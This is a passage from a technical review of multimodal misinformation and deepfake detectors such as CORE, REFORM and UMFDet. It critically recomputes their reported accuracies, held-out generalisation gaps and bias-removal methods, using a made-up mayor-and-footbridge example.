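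MiD-VLM, which Prasad and Chakravarthi presented in October 2026, reached an F1 of 0.968 and an accuracy of 96.1% on DGM4+. These are in-distribution scores. The detector trained on 3,500 pairs from DGM4+, and the test used the 750 pairs of the dataset's own validation split. The researchers also used those 750 pairs to decide which version of the model to keep, which makes the scores slightly optimistic. HAMMER was built for DGM4, so the gap between 19.1% and 96.1% mostly shows the value of training on the right kind of fake. (Their table also lists HAMMER's accuracy on the original DGM4 as 93.19%. That figure is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random fake above a random genuine pair. Its accuracy was 86.39%, according to *Unleashing the Potential of Consistency Learning* (2025).)

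MiD-VLM appears to detect fakes mainly by measuring how well the picture and caption fit. It combines SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP, with DINOv2, which encodes only images, and passes the result to a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model. Removing DINOv2 raised the F1 for telling fakes from genuine pairs from 0.965 to 0.977. A good measure of fit is enough for DGM4+, but it would help little against SAMM's face swaps.

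MiD-VLM often recognised a fake without locating the problem, failing to mark any misleading words in 207 of the 446 manipulated pairs. Prasad and Chakravarthi want to catch genuine photographs with misleading captions, but all the content in DGM4+ is synthetic, according to its makers. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector works on press photographs.

### Whether deepfake detectors help

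If a forger has made the picture and text match, an obvious response is to check the picture for signs of editing. Deepfake detectors do this by looking for unnatural textures, irregular noise and similar traces in the pixels. *Fact or Fake?* (Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether such detectors help to verify claims made with an image and text.

One study compared five deepfake detectors, which took only the image as input, with a fact-checking system that examined both image and text. In this system, a vision-language model chooses tools such as web search and image analysis, and collects evidence about the text and the image separately. Then one model writes an argument that the item is false, another writes an argument that it is true, and a third gives the verdict. In a hybrid version, the system also received a deepfake detector's verdict and confidence as evidence.

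| System | MMFakeBench, accuracy | MMFakeBench, F1 | DGM4, accuracy | DGM4, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five deepfake detectors (range) | 26–79% | 0.25–0.53 | 45–51% | 0.33–0.49 |
| Fact-checking system | 82% | 0.81 | 55% | 0.55 |
| Fact-checking system with a deepfake detector | 76% | 0.74 | 51% | 0.51 |

Adding the detector made the system perform worse on both datasets. In one case, a face-swapped photograph was so realistic that the detector labeled it real with high confidence. The system stopped examining the image early, both debaters cited the detector's result, and the judge accepted the item as true.

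The comparison between the two versions of the fact-checking system is more reliable than the comparison with the detectors alone. The published precision, recall and F1 appear to be averages of the scores for true items and for false items. One detector, FatFormer, has an average recall of 0.53 and an accuracy of 79% on MMFakeBench. On a dataset where 70% of items are false, that average recall allows an accuracy of at most 72%. Sagar and colleagues may have scored the detectors on a different mix of items or against different labels.

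The deepfake detector may have done harm for two reasons, which the experiment doesn't separate. The first is that the detectors were inaccurate, and unreliable evidence can easily make a fact-checker worse. On DGM4, where about 80% of the fakes have an edited face, all five detectors had an average recall of 0.49 or 0.50, no better than always giving the same answer. The second reason would apply even to a perfect detector. If someone joins the Lesk caption to the courthouse photograph, the detector would correctly find that the photograph is unedited, but a fact-checker might wrongly treat that finding as support for the caption. Giving the system the true answer about whether each image was edited would show how much harm this second mistake causes.

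Sagar and colleagues conclude that fact-checking should assess the claim that image and text make together, and treat a deepfake detector's output as an optional hint at most. The first conclusion is sound, because an unedited photograph can illustrate a lie and an edited one can accompany a true report. The second is well supported for the five detectors they tested, but it might not hold for a detector that reliably recognises the edits in question.

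Their DGM4 scores also show why a benchmark's labels have to fit the question being asked. DGM4 labels a pair fake if anyone manipulated it, even if the caption is still true. If someone changes Brandt's smile to a frown but keeps the original caption, a fact-checker could correctly find that Brandt opened the footbridge and still be marked wrong. This may partly explain why the fact-checking system was right on only 55% of DGM4.

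### A test grid

A developer can avoid this confusion by labelling separately whether each test item's image is edited, whether its text is true, and whether the two match. An image and text match if someone who recognises the people and places would see no conflict between them. The table uses the Lesk photographs to show how each kind of detector is likely to fail.

| Image | Text | Pair | Example | Expected failure |
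|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | True | Matching | The ribbon photograph with its own caption | Few errors, though a fact-checking system may reject a true local story if it finds no coverage |
| Real | True | Not matching | The courthouse photograph with the ribbon caption; or a report on the bridge's budget with a picture of a flag | A mismatch detector flags both, although the second is honest; a text checker accepts both |
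| Real | False | Matching | The ribbon photograph with "Mayor Brandt opens the Lesk footbridge a year late", when it opened on time | Mismatch and deepfake detectors accept it; only outside evidence can expose it |
| Real | False | Not matching | A photograph of the empty, intact bridge with "The Lesk footbridge lies in ruins" | A deepfake detector accepts it, and a fact-checking system may treat that as support |
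| Edited | True | Matching | The ribbon photograph with a crack painted into the bridge; or with a passer-by erased | Mismatch detectors and text checkers accept both; a deepfake detector may flag the harmless edit as readily as the crack |
| Edited | True | Not matching | A film star's face above Brandt's name | A text checker accepts it; a mismatch detector needs to recognise the face |
| Edited | False | Matching | The film star's face above the film star's name | A mismatch detector accepts it; a deepfake detector may miss an unfamiliar editing program |
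| Edited | False | Not matching | The film star's face with "Mayor Brandt celebrates her acquittal" | Few misses, so many items of this kind inflate the average |

Existing datasets can fill several of the rows. NewsCLIPpings has true captions with the wrong photograph, DGM4 has swapped faces with the original name, and SAMM has swapped faces with a matching name. MDSM's fabricated texts can supply false captions for unedited photographs, and VERITE has real cases of both wrong photographs and false captions. The developer will probably have to collect both the honest pairs that use stock pictures and the harmless edits, because these datasets weren't designed to include them.

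The developer should report accuracy for each row, and separately for honest and misleading items where a row contains both. With 200 items in a group, the margin of error is at most about seven percentage points either way, which is small enough to reveal a detector that accepts nearly every matching fake or flags nearly every stock picture. The developer should also use the language model that wrote the false captions to rewrite some of the true ones without changing their meaning. If the detector flags these true captions only after they are rewritten, it has learned to recognise the language model's style.

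## Leaving a manipulation type or a dataset out of training

A detector's results on known kinds of forgery are weak evidence of how it will perform on kinds that don't exist yet. The closest available test is to leave a known kind out of training and then test the detector on it. Researchers either exclude one manipulation type within a dataset, or train on some datasets and test on another.

### The two designs

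To hold out a manipulation type, a developer removes every example of it from the training data, then tests the detector on that type mixed with genuine items. To hold out swapped faces, for example, the developer might train the detector on wrong photographs and false captions, then test it on the ribbon photograph with a film star's face. The news outlets and the labelling rule stay the same, so a fall in accuracy mostly reflects the new type.

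Fakes of different types can have a lot in common. In MDSM, Zhang and colleagues used one vision-language model to write the text for three of the five kinds of fake. If a developer leaves only swapped faces with fabricated text out of training, the training data still contains other swapped faces and plenty of text by that model. A stricter test would remove every combination that includes a swapped face and use test captions that the model didn't write.

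Holding out a whole dataset is closer to real use, because the editing software, the outlets and the share of false items all change at once, but this makes it hard to tell which change lowered accuracy. A change of outlet alone can lower it. When Zhang and colleagues trained their detector AMD on DGM4's *Guardian* pairs, it classified 84.6% of other *Guardian* pairs correctly, but only about 71% of pairs from three other outlets. *Cultivating Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Multimodal Manipulation Detection* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the same test on REFORM, a detector that learns to write an explanation along with its verdict. REFORM did much better than AMD on the *Guardian*, at 91.1%, but hardly better on the other outlets, at about 72%.

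Both designs need a second score for comparison, because a low held-out score could simply mean that the test is hard. The developer should train the same detector on the target data and test it on the same items:

generalisation gap = score after training on the target − score with the target left out

Sharma and Patil (2026) measured this gap with matching test sets in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* They combined five image encoders, five text encoders, three ways of joining image and text, and three simple classifiers, for 225 detectors per dataset. They trained only the classifiers. Besides MMFakeBench, they used MiRAGeNews, which contains AI-generated news with pictures, and VLDBench, a collection of articles with images. The table gives the average AUC, which measures how reliably a detector ranks false items above true ones. Guessing gives 50%, whatever the share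 of false items.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | AUC after training on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | MiRAGeNews | 67.7% | 94.6% |
| VLDBench | MiRAGeNews | 53.1% | 94.6% |
| MiRAGeNews | MMFakeBench | 69.3% | 82.9% |
| VLDBench | MMFakeBench | 54.7% | 82.9% |
| MMFakeBench | VLDBench | 56.6% | 68.4% |
| MiRAGeNews | VLDBench | 48.9% | 68.4% |

The gap averages about 24 points but varies widely between pairs of datasets. Detectors trained on MiRAGeNews ranked MMFakeBench items fairly well and VLDBench items no better than chance. A developer who tested only one of these pairs could conclude that the detectors generalise fairly well or not at all, depending on the pair.

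### CORE's premise

Unlike Sharma and Patil's detectors, CORE, which Shen and colleagues presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, is designed to handle new types of manipulation. Its premise is that every manipulated item contains a conflict. The picture and caption may contradict each other, one of them may contradict common knowledge, or an edited part of a picture may not match the lighting around it. A detector that has learned to find such conflicts might not need examples of each new forgery method.

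The claim that all misinformation conflicts with world knowledge is either too strong or nearly true by definition. The caption "Mayor Brandt opens the Lesk footbridge a year late" fits the ribbon photograph and conflicts only with the planned opening date, which a model is unlikely to have. If that counts as a conflict with world knowledge, every false claim contains one, but a detector can find the conflict only if it has the relevant fact. Surprising true news can also look like a conflict. Shen and colleagues give the example of a false report that Donald Trump has won a football award, but a football association could give a president a prize.

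They argue that current vision-language models have the necessary knowledge but don't separate concepts well enough to use it. On 200 multiple-choice questions about subjects such as politics, culture and science, two small vision-language models averaged 96%, compared with 41% for CLIP and another older encoder. They then extracted one of the small models' (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) internal representations of 100 things connected with the US presidency, such as Camp David, and 100 connected with football awards. A simple classifier trained on these representations told the two groups apart only 61% of the time.

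### A corpus of conflicts

To teach a model about conflicts, Shen and colleagues built examples with the conflict written out. They took 100,000 image-caption pairs from SAMM, the dataset of edited faces with matching captions, and searched Google for background on each. They gave each pair, its background and a description of the manipulation to one of three large models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen3-VL-Plus), which explained why the item was false, and the other two models checked the explanation. One model then reduced the explanation to two conflicting elements and the source of each, and the other two checked the result.

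In the Trump example, the elements might be "US president", from world knowledge, and "football award", from the caption. The finished corpus has 14,000 items. About 37% of the elements come from images, 33% from world knowledge and 30% from captions. Five people checked 1,000 items and accepted 993.

That pass rate shows that the explanations are plausible, but not that anyone could have found the conflicts unaided. The model that wrote each explanation had been told that the item was false and how it had been altered. A harder test would mix in genuine items without telling the models which were which, and count how often they reported a conflict in the genuine ones.

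### Two stages of training

The first stage uses 50,000 ordinary web images and no misinformation. Each image comes with one phrase that describes something in the picture and three similar phrases that don't. The model learns to pick the phrase that fits, while a small added component called the aligner learns to find the part of the picture that matches a phrase. The second stage needs the aligner because the corpus describes every conflict in words, even when one of the conflicting elements is visible only in the image.

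In the second stage, the model turns each of the two conflicting elements into a list of numbers. If an element comes from the image, the aligner supplies the numbers from the picture. The main loss is

L = 1 / (1 + e^−(s·c + b))

where c is the cosine similarity of the two lists, from −1 to 1, and s and b set the scale and offset. With s = 5 and b = 0, for example, a similarity of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.98, a similarity of 0 gives 0.50, and a similarity of −0.8 gives 0.02. Training therefore pushes "US president" and "football award" apart. The loss that Wu and colleagues used for reversed claims also kept paraphrases close together, but this one only pushes. It doesn't teach the model which unusual combinations are harmless.

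A second loss trains the model to answer "real" or "fake" and, for fakes, to name the two elements and their sources. After both stages, the developer can fine-tune the model on a few examples of a new manipulation, training it only to answer whether the news is real or fake. Shen and colleagues built one version of CORE on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and another on Gemma 3 4B. The figures below are for the Qwen version unless stated otherwise.

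### Which parts matter

Shen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, then fine-tuned each version on 500 examples from the target dataset, or 300 for MMFakeBench. The scores below are each version's average over DGM4, MDSM, MMFakeBench and NewsCLIPpings.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.5% |
| Second stage without the loss that separates conflicting elements | 60.7% |
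| No second stage | 67.8% |
| No first stage | 67.9% |
| Second stage without the written answers | 71.3% |
| Full CORE | 72.4% |

Removing the separating loss caused a 12-point drop, while removing the whole second stage caused a drop of less than five. Training on the written answers alone therefore left the model about seven points worse than skipping the stage, and much of the separating loss's benefit comes from preventing that harm. The paper nevertheless cites the 12-point drop as proof that separating conflicts is central. The written answers may teach the model habits specific to SAMM. Shen and colleagues suspect something similar in another experiment, where enlarging the corpus from 14,000 to 38,000 items slightly lowered accuracy.

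The first stage, which used no false news in its training data, produced about two thirds of CORE's gain over the plain model by itself. Practice at matching phrases to pictures seems to help a detector a great deal, even if the theory about conflicts is wrong. But all these versions were trained on the target dataset, so the experiment doesn't show which part helps with a manipulation type or dataset the detector has never seen.

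### CORE on held-out types and datasets

Shen and colleagues tested detectors on held-out manipulation types in DGM4 and MDSM. They trained on 1,000 items made up of genuine news and every manipulation type except one, then tested on the omitted type and genuine news. On MDSM, the Qwen and Gemma versions of CORE beat the best other detector by over 14 and 12 points. However, CORE had already been trained on edited faces from SAMM, so the held-out face edits in MDSM were not entirely new to it.

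The cross-dataset test is harder. The researchers drew 3,000 training items from three of the four datasets and tested on the full test set of the fourth.

| Accuracy on the dataset left out | NewsCLIPpings | DGM4 | MMFakeBench | MDSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 40.2% | 42.1% | 46.1% | 40.3% |
| FKA-Owl | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 42.9% |
| HAMMER | 50.3% | 47.2% | 54.1% | 46.5% |
| CORE | 60.3% | 57.3% | 62.6% | 63.4% |

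CORE scores clearly higher than the earlier detectors, but this table alone doesn't show whether its score drops less when the data changes. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues trained the same detectors on samples of various sizes from the target dataset, which provides the missing scores. They don't compare the two sets of results. The table below gives the gaps, in percentage points, between the held-out scores and the scores after training on 750 target items, or 350 for MMFakeBench.

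| Target dataset | HAMMER: trained on target → left out | CORE: trained on target → left out |
|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings | 57.3 → 50.3 (−7.0) | 71.0 → 60.3 (−10.7) |
| DGM4 | 56.9 → 47.2 (−9.7) | 65.4 → 57.3 (−8.1) |
| MMFakeBench | 68.2 → 54.1 (−14.1) | 79.4 → 62.6 (−16.8) |
| MDSM | 62.2 → 46.5 (−15.7) | 74.5 → 63.4 (−11.1) |
| Average | 61.1 → 49.5 (−11.6) | 72.6 → 60.9 (−11.7) |

HAMMER and CORE both lose about 12 points on average when the target is left out of training, even though they then train on at least four times as many items. CORE is more accurate in both conditions, but its drop isn't clearly smaller. Its average with the target left out is about the same as HAMMER's after training on the target.

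Equal losses don't necessarily mean equal robustness, because HAMMER started with a smaller advantage over guessing. On NewsCLIPpings, where half the pairs are false and guessing gives 50%, HAMMER lost nearly all of its seven-point advantage, while CORE kept about half of its 21 points. A small loss can also mean that a detector learned little from the target data in the first place, which is the main reason FKA-Owl and AMD each lost only about six points on average.

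The gap also depends on how much target data the detectors are trained on for comparison. After training on all of MDSM, HAMMER reached 86.1% and CORE 88.5%, which makes their gaps about 40 and 25 points. After training on 200,000 NewsCLIPpings pairs, they reached 64.2% and 81.9%, which makes their gaps about 14 and 22 points, so CORE's gap is smaller than HAMMER's on MDSM but larger on NewsCLIPpings.

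These subtractions assume that both experiments used the same test items. Shen and colleagues specify the full test set for the held-out experiment but don't explicitly say which items they used for the other one. The items probably match on MMFakeBench, because the target-trained detectors learned from its validation set, which leaves the 10,000 test pairs for testing. The MDSM gaps are less certain than the others, because the untrained model Qwen3-VL-235B scores 56.2% on MDSM in the CORE paper but averages only 33.3% in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues gave the model six options, which may explain the difference, but a different selection of items could too.

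It's also unclear how much of CORE's lead comes from its special training, because the held-out comparison doesn't include plain Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained on the same 3,000 items. The closest substitute is an experiment in which Shen and colleagues asked untrained models to name two conflicting elements and then decide whether the item was real. The plain Qwen model averaged 48.5%, well below CORE. But a much larger model, Seed-VL-1.6, averaged 59.6%, almost as high as held-out CORE, and beat it on NewsCLIPpings by four points. For a platform that can run a large model, CORE's training may add little on an unfamiliar dataset.

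### What the accuracies leave out

An accuracy of 62.6% on MMFakeBench is worse than always answering "false". *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025) reports that 7,700 of the dataset's 11,000 pairs are false, so that strategy would score 70%, higher than every held-out detector and higher than HAMMER even after training on the target. About 66% of the pairs in DGM4 are fake, so if its test set has the same mix, always answering "false" would also beat CORE, with or without target training.

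CORE may still have learned something. If it caught 62.6% of the false items and let through 62.6% of the true ones, it would be more useful than a program that flags everything. But on a test set that is 70% false, an accuracy of 62.6% could mean a balanced accuracy anywhere from about 45% to 73%, and narrowing that range would require separate figures for true and false items. CORE's clearest held-out result is the 60.3% on NewsCLIPpings, which has equal numbers of true and false items, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same.

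REFORM's results show how much the separate figures can change our assessment of a detector. Wang and colleagues trained it on their own dataset, ROM, which has 704,456 pairs with edited faces, replaced backgrounds, generated pictures and fabricated text. They then tested it without further training on the MMFakeBench test set, which has 7,000 false and 3,000 true items. Its accuracy was 63.7%, and its precision, recall and F1 were all about 74%. These figures imply the following:

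| | REFORM | Always "false" |
|---|---|---|
| False items flagged, of 7,000 | 5,180 | 7,000 |
| True items let through, of 3,000 | about 1,190 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 63.7% | 70.0% |
| F1 (false items) | 74.1% | 82.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 57% | 50% |

REFORM wrongly flagged about 60% of the true items. Wang and colleagues conclude that its F1 is far ahead of those of larger models, the best of which got 52.5% on the test set, but the larger models' scores appear to be macro averages, meaning F1 averaged over both classes. One of these models, InstructBLIP-13B, has an accuracy of 69.8% and an F1 of only 41.1%, which is almost exactly the macro F1 from always answering "false". REFORM's macro F1 would be about 57%, so its lead would shrink from 22 points to about four. Not all of the manipulation types were new to REFORM, because ROM, like MMFakeBench, contains generated pictures.

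Scores below 50% are also hard to interpret without separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. On DGM4, a detector that flagged 41% of items at random would score 47.2%, the same as HAMMER, because most of the items are false. But AMD scored 40.2% on NewsCLIPpings, a balanced dataset where a detector that had learned nothing should score about 50%. It still scored only 40.4% after training on 100 pairs from that dataset, and 46.7% after 750. Perhaps AMD had learned a cue and applied it the wrong way round. AMD replies in text, so some of its answers may also have been counted as errors because they weren't in the expected form. Publishing the number of unusable answers along with sensitivity and specificity would help to explain the low scores. Until then, AMD's results are weak evidence about how trained detectors generalise.

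### How new the held-out data was

CORE's corpus comes from SAMM, which resembles MDSM. Shen and colleagues took SAMM's photographs from the VisualNews and GoodNews collections, and Zhang and colleagues used the same two collections plus a third for MDSM. Each team edited faces with four programs, three of which were the same (SimSwap, StyleCLIP and HFGI). Leaving MDSM out of the 3,000 training items therefore didn't remove these programs' traces from CORE's training.

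The results are consistent with this similarity giving CORE some advantage. CORE led the best earlier detector by 16.9 points on MDSM and by 8.5 to 10.1 points on the other three datasets. Without MDSM, its average lead falls from 11.4 points to 9.5. The similarity can't explain the whole lead, because NewsCLIPpings contains no edited faces.

To check for overlap, Shen and colleagues used CLIP to compare their training items with the four test sets, inspected the 200 most similar pairs by eye and found no duplicates. CORE is therefore unlikely to have memorised many test items, but the check can't detect shared editing software. It could also miss a photograph that appears in both places with different captions, because the similarity score adds image and text comparisons together. Training HAMMER on the same SAMM items before the held-out test would be more informative. If CORE's extra lead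 on MDSM disappeared, that lead probably came from training on similar edits.

A smaller experiment used news that the models couldn't have seen in training. Shen and colleagues collected 100 false items from social media, most about events in 2025. CORE classified 74% correctly, FKA-Owl 52%, HAMMER 48% and AMD 44%. The margin of error is nine or ten points either way, so CORE flagged more of these items than the others. But all 100 items were false, and a program that always answered "false" would have scored 100%. CORE may be more likely to flag any item, true or false. Adding 100 true reports about the same events would test this, especially if some were surprising.

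### A hundred examples of the new kind

CORE's advantage is clearer when a developer has a few examples of the new manipulation. After fine-tuning on 100 items from the target dataset, CORE averaged 66.6% over the four datasets, compared with 60.9% when trained on 3,000 items from the other three. That gain closed about half of the gap to its score with 750 (or 350) target items. HAMMER rose only from 49.5% to 51.9%, which closed about a fifth of its gap.

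Part of this difference may again come from CORE's earlier training on SAMM, but the comparison still suggests that a platform facing a new kind of forgery should label a hundred examples of it before collecting thousands more of the old kinds. Shen and colleagues give one score for each sample size, and a different hundred examples could produce a noticeably different score. A developer should therefore repeat the fine-tuning on several random samples and test each time on the same items, kept out of training. Those items should include enough genuine news to show whether the detector has become better at recognising the forgery or is just labelling more items false.

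## Retraining for breadth: pooled data, bias removal and adaptation

A developer can retrain a detector that fails a held-out test. Retraining can add more kinds of misinformation, teach the detector to explain its verdicts, stop it from using particular cues, or prepare it for new subjects and events. These methods need different data and rely on different assumptions about what will stay the same.

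### Pooling human-made and AI-made misinformation

Pooling means training one detector on several kinds of misinformation, in the hope that future fakes will resemble something in the training data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media*, point out that platforms usually don't know whether a person or a program made a misleading post, so they can't choose between a rumour detector and a detector of AI-made media. Li and colleagues built a pooled dataset, OmniFake, whose current version has 98,592 image-text pairs in five classes: real posts, human-crafted misinformation, manipulated images, manipulated text, and pairs with both manipulated. The first two classes come from r/Fakeddit, the Reddit collection that Stepanova and Ross used. Software made the other three from real posts, for example by swapping faces, replacing objects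 or rewriting headlines.

The detector UMFDet adapts Florence-2, which AMD also uses. After the encoder has combined the image and title, a router scores three "experts", which are small networks for real, human-crafted and AI-made items. The highest-scoring expert processes the item, and the language model then writes the answer. This lets UMFDet learn about rumours and swapped faces in partly separate weights.

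The router chose the right expert for 90.43% of items, or 91.03% with two extra losses. But choosing an expert means deciding whether an item is real, human-crafted or AI-made, so the 91% measures how well the router classifies familiar data and doesn't show that specialised experts help. Better evidence comes from accuracy over the five classes, which was 74.1% without experts, 76.4% with them, and 82.5% with the experts and both extra losses. Since those losses hardly changed the routing, most of the gain must have come from elsewhere in the model.

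UMFDet often labels software-altered text as human-crafted misinformation and sometimes confuses manipulated images with pairs in which both image and text are manipulated. Neither mistake matters to a platform that only needs a true-or-false verdict. It also confuses some real posts with altered text, which is more serious. One of the extra losses lowers the similarity between image and text for human-crafted fakes, which trains UMFDet to treat a mismatch as a sign of falsehood.

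The most impressive published result is UMFDet's zero-shot gain of 20.47 F1 points over FKA-Owl on the human-crafted part of FineFake, a dataset that covers several subjects and platforms. UMFDet's reported F1 there is 69.38%, but its precision of 55.81% and recall of 71.65% give an F1 of only 62.7%, which would reduce the gain to about 14 points. UMFDet also classified just 46% of FineFake's real items as real. Its balanced accuracy works out at 58.8%, which is better than FKA-Owl's 48.4% but not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

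Li and colleagues also trained HAMMER on OmniFake, which helps separate the effect of the data from that of the experts. On MMFakeBench, HAMMER was right 58.2% of the time and UMFDet 61.1%, both below the 70% from always answering "false". On DGM4, UMFDet scored 83.1% after training on that dataset but only 53.2% without it, a drop of 30 points, compared with 33 for HAMMER. On 100 recent news items, UMFDet scored 52% and HAMMER 48%, a difference well within the margin of error. The experts seem to add a few points, but training on the pooled data doesn't prevent a large drop on an unfamiliar dataset.

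The source of the pooled data may be part of the reason. Because r/Fakeddit labels posts by subreddit, UMFDet could separate real posts from human-crafted misinformation by the forum's style. Adding datasets won't fix this if each new source supplies mostly one label. Developers should look for sources that contain both true and false items, and take each kind of misinformation from more than one source.

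### Training on explanations

A developer can add more information about each fake instead of adding more kinds of fakes. Wang and colleagues, who presented REFORM at the ACL conference in July 2026, argue that a detector trained only on verdicts learns superficial traces of editing, and that reasons would carry over better to unfamiliar fakes. CORE's written conflicts are based on a similar idea.

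To produce the reasons, a vision-language model with 30 billion parameters, InternVL3.5, received each training pair with its correct label and wrote an explanation. REFORM has one component that writes verdicts and another that writes explanations. Training has three stages:

1. Most of REFORM stays fixed while the explanation writer learns to reproduce the explanations. A few adjustable lists of numbers learn to carry the clues it needs.
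2. Most of the remaining weights become adjustable, and REFORM learns to write verdicts and explanations together. A penalty applies if its internal representations of the two are too dissimilar.
3. In reinforcement learning, REFORM writes several answers to each item, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer scores well if the verdict is right, the edit is correctly located, the format is valid and the explanation fits the predicted type of manipulation.

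When Wang and colleagues trained on pairs from the *New York Times*, average accuracy across five news outlets was 84.9% without explanations and 87.8% with them. Adding the similarity penalty and reinforcement learning raised it only to 88.2%.

The published scores don't show that explanations help most on unfamiliar material, although they were expected to. The table compares REFORM with AMD, which learns only from verdicts and locations.

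| Trained on | Detector | Same outlet | Average of the other four | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | AMD | 94.1% | 83.9% | 10.3 points |
| *New York Times* | REFORM | 96.7% | 86.1% | 10.6 points |
| *Guardian* | AMD | 91.1% | 75.2% | 15.9 points |
| *Guardian* | REFORM | 94.0% | 78.4% | 15.7 points |

REFORM is two or three points better almost everywhere, but a change of outlet costs it as much as it costs AMD.

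It's also unclear whether REFORM reasons in any useful sense. The component that writes the verdict doesn't use the explanation, so moderators can't treat the explanation as a record of how REFORM reached its decision. Switching explanations off makes the detector about 13 times faster without changing any verdicts. When the researchers had a model a tenth the size write the training explanations, accuracy fell by less than a point. They present this as robustness, but it could also mean that the details of the reasoning matter little. Still, a human check of 350 items found that the explanations mentioned about 83% of the relevant evidence. *ReAlign*, a paper on detecting AI-generated images, likewise describes the contribution of explanatory texts to detection as unclear. Shuffling the explanations among items with the same type of manipulation could test whether the details matter. If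 the explanations still improved detection by as much, reasoning about the individual item couldn't be the cause.

### Training the encoder to hide a cue

More data and better explanations still leave a detector free to use any cue that lowers its loss. Bias removal takes chosen cues away. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Evidence-aware Fake News Detection via Dual Adversarial Debiasing*, apply it to the problem that Hansen and colleagues found, which is that evidence-aware detectors can predict the label without comparing the claim with the documents. Their method, Dual Adversarial Learning (DAL), can be added to existing detectors and works as follows:

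1. The encoder turns the words of the claim and the documents into lists of numbers. DAL averages the lists for the claim and, separately, those for each document, before the detector compares the two.
2. With the detector's weights fixed, two small networks called discriminators learn to predict the truth label. One receives only the claim's average, and the other only the documents' averages.
3. With the discriminators' weights fixed, the detector trains to lower its own loss and raise theirs.
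4. Steps 2 and 3 alternate until the results stop improving.

In step 3, the detector minimises

L = L(verdict) − α L(claim only) − β L(documents only)

where α and β set the strength of the removal. Suppose α is 1 and we ignore the documents. A verdict loss of 0.40 and a claim-only loss of 0.30 give a total of 0.10. If the encoder hides a telltale cue, the claim-only loss might rise to 0.69, which is what a coin flip would score. Even if the verdict loss also rises, to 0.45, the total falls to −0.24. Training therefore accepts somewhat worse verdicts in exchange for hiding the cue.

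Liu and colleagues added DAL to four detectors and tested them across two fact-checking websites, using the larger versions of the PolitiFact and Snopes datasets. The table gives macro F1.

| Detector | Trained and tested on PolitiFact | Trained on Snopes, tested on PolitiFact | The same with DAL | Trained and tested on Snopes | Trained on PolitiFact, tested on Snopes | The same with DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
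| BERT | 65.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 | 67.1 | 55.7 | 56.5 |
| DeClarE | 65.1 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 66.4 | 54.9 | 57.9 |
| MAC | 66.1 | 54.8 | 58.1 | 67.3 | 54.4 | 57.9 |
| GET | 65.7 | 54.7 | 57.8 | 67.4 | 54.2 | 58.1 |

DAL helped every time, by an average of 3.3 points, and closed about a quarter of the gap. It also beat two methods that give less weight to training examples with obvious cues. When each dataset was split by topic instead, DAL's gains ranged from one point to nearly eight. Removing both cues worked better than removing either one alone, so the claims and the documents each contained something misleading. But scores below 60 on a new website are still poor, and most of the gap must come from something DAL doesn't remove.

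The method can also remove useful information. If a search result calls the story of the footbridge's closure a hoax, the word "hoax" predicts the label even without the claim, so DAL trains the encoder to hide it. This helps with the reversed claim, but for the original claim the word is excellent evidence, and the part of the detector that compares claim and article can lose it too because it depends on the same encoder. A similar problem arises with claims so absurd that anyone could reject them without evidence. If such cues still predict the label once the detector is in use, hiding them will reduce accuracy.

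Choosing α and β is difficult for the same reason. The cues still work on validation data from the training website, so the best-scoring setting may remove too little bias. Liu and colleagues chose their settings on such data in their cross-website test, which kept the test fair but may have understated what DAL can do. A developer should choose the settings on data from a third source. Removing too much is also risky, and the researchers suspect this is why a rival method, which subtracts the prediction of a deliberately biased model, sometimes did worse than no bias removal at all.

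Changing the data can have a similar effect. If every claim and its reversal appear with the same documents, a detector can't predict the label from the documents alone. Rewriting all items in a neutral style, as SMF does, can weaken stylistic cues without a discriminator.

### Features that stay the same across subjects

Liu and colleagues compared DAL with EANN, an older detector whose discriminator predicts which event a post is about instead of whether it is true. Training against this discriminator is a form of domain-invariant training, where a domain is a subject or event. The aim is for the encoder to produce numbers from which the domain can't be predicted, so that a classifier trained on politics can't rely on politicians' names. This assumes that the remaining features are related to truth in the same way in every domain.

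Pursued too far, this aim conflicts with accuracy. Suppose the encoder's numbers have exactly the same distribution in two domains. Any classifier that uses them must then flag the same share of items, r, in both. If the true shares of false items are π₁ and π₂, the error rates are at least |r − π₁| and |r − π₂|, so

error₁ + error₂ ≥ |π₁ − π₂|

If 51% of political items and 22% of entertainment items are false, a classifier's error rates on the two domains must add up to at least 29 percentage points, however good it is. Sampling the same share of false items from each domain during training removes this constraint.

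Many adaptation methods also need some data from the new domain, which may not exist when a crisis begins. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains*, therefore trained their detector, DAUD, on two domains and tested it on a third that was excluded from training. DAUD uses information about both the story and the people who share it. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, first summarises each article's tone, structure, logic and sources. It then writes a profile of each user, predicts which past articles the user reposted, and revises the profile when a prediction is wrong. It also uses the profile to predict how the user would react to other articles and to write comments in the user's style.

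DAUD encodes all this material and tries to separate the features that help judge truth in every domain from those specific to one. It then combines the remaining features of the article with those of its audience. The table compares DAUD with MMHT, the strongest of the other detectors when training included the target domain.

| F1 by target domain | DAUD, target in training | DAUD, target left out | MMHT, target in training | MMHT, target left out |
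|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 96.5 | 78.0 | 95.1 | 74.1 |
| Entertainment | 89.1 | 73.3 | 86.9 | 71.7 |
| COVID-19 | 92.3 | 73.0 | 88.8 | 70.6 |

DAUD had the highest score in every column that included it, but both its score and MMHT's fell by about 18 points on average when the target domain was left out. EANN scored between 52 and 58 on the left-out domains. REAL-FND, a quite different detector, started much lower but lost fewer than five points on average and scored higher than MMHT on politics.

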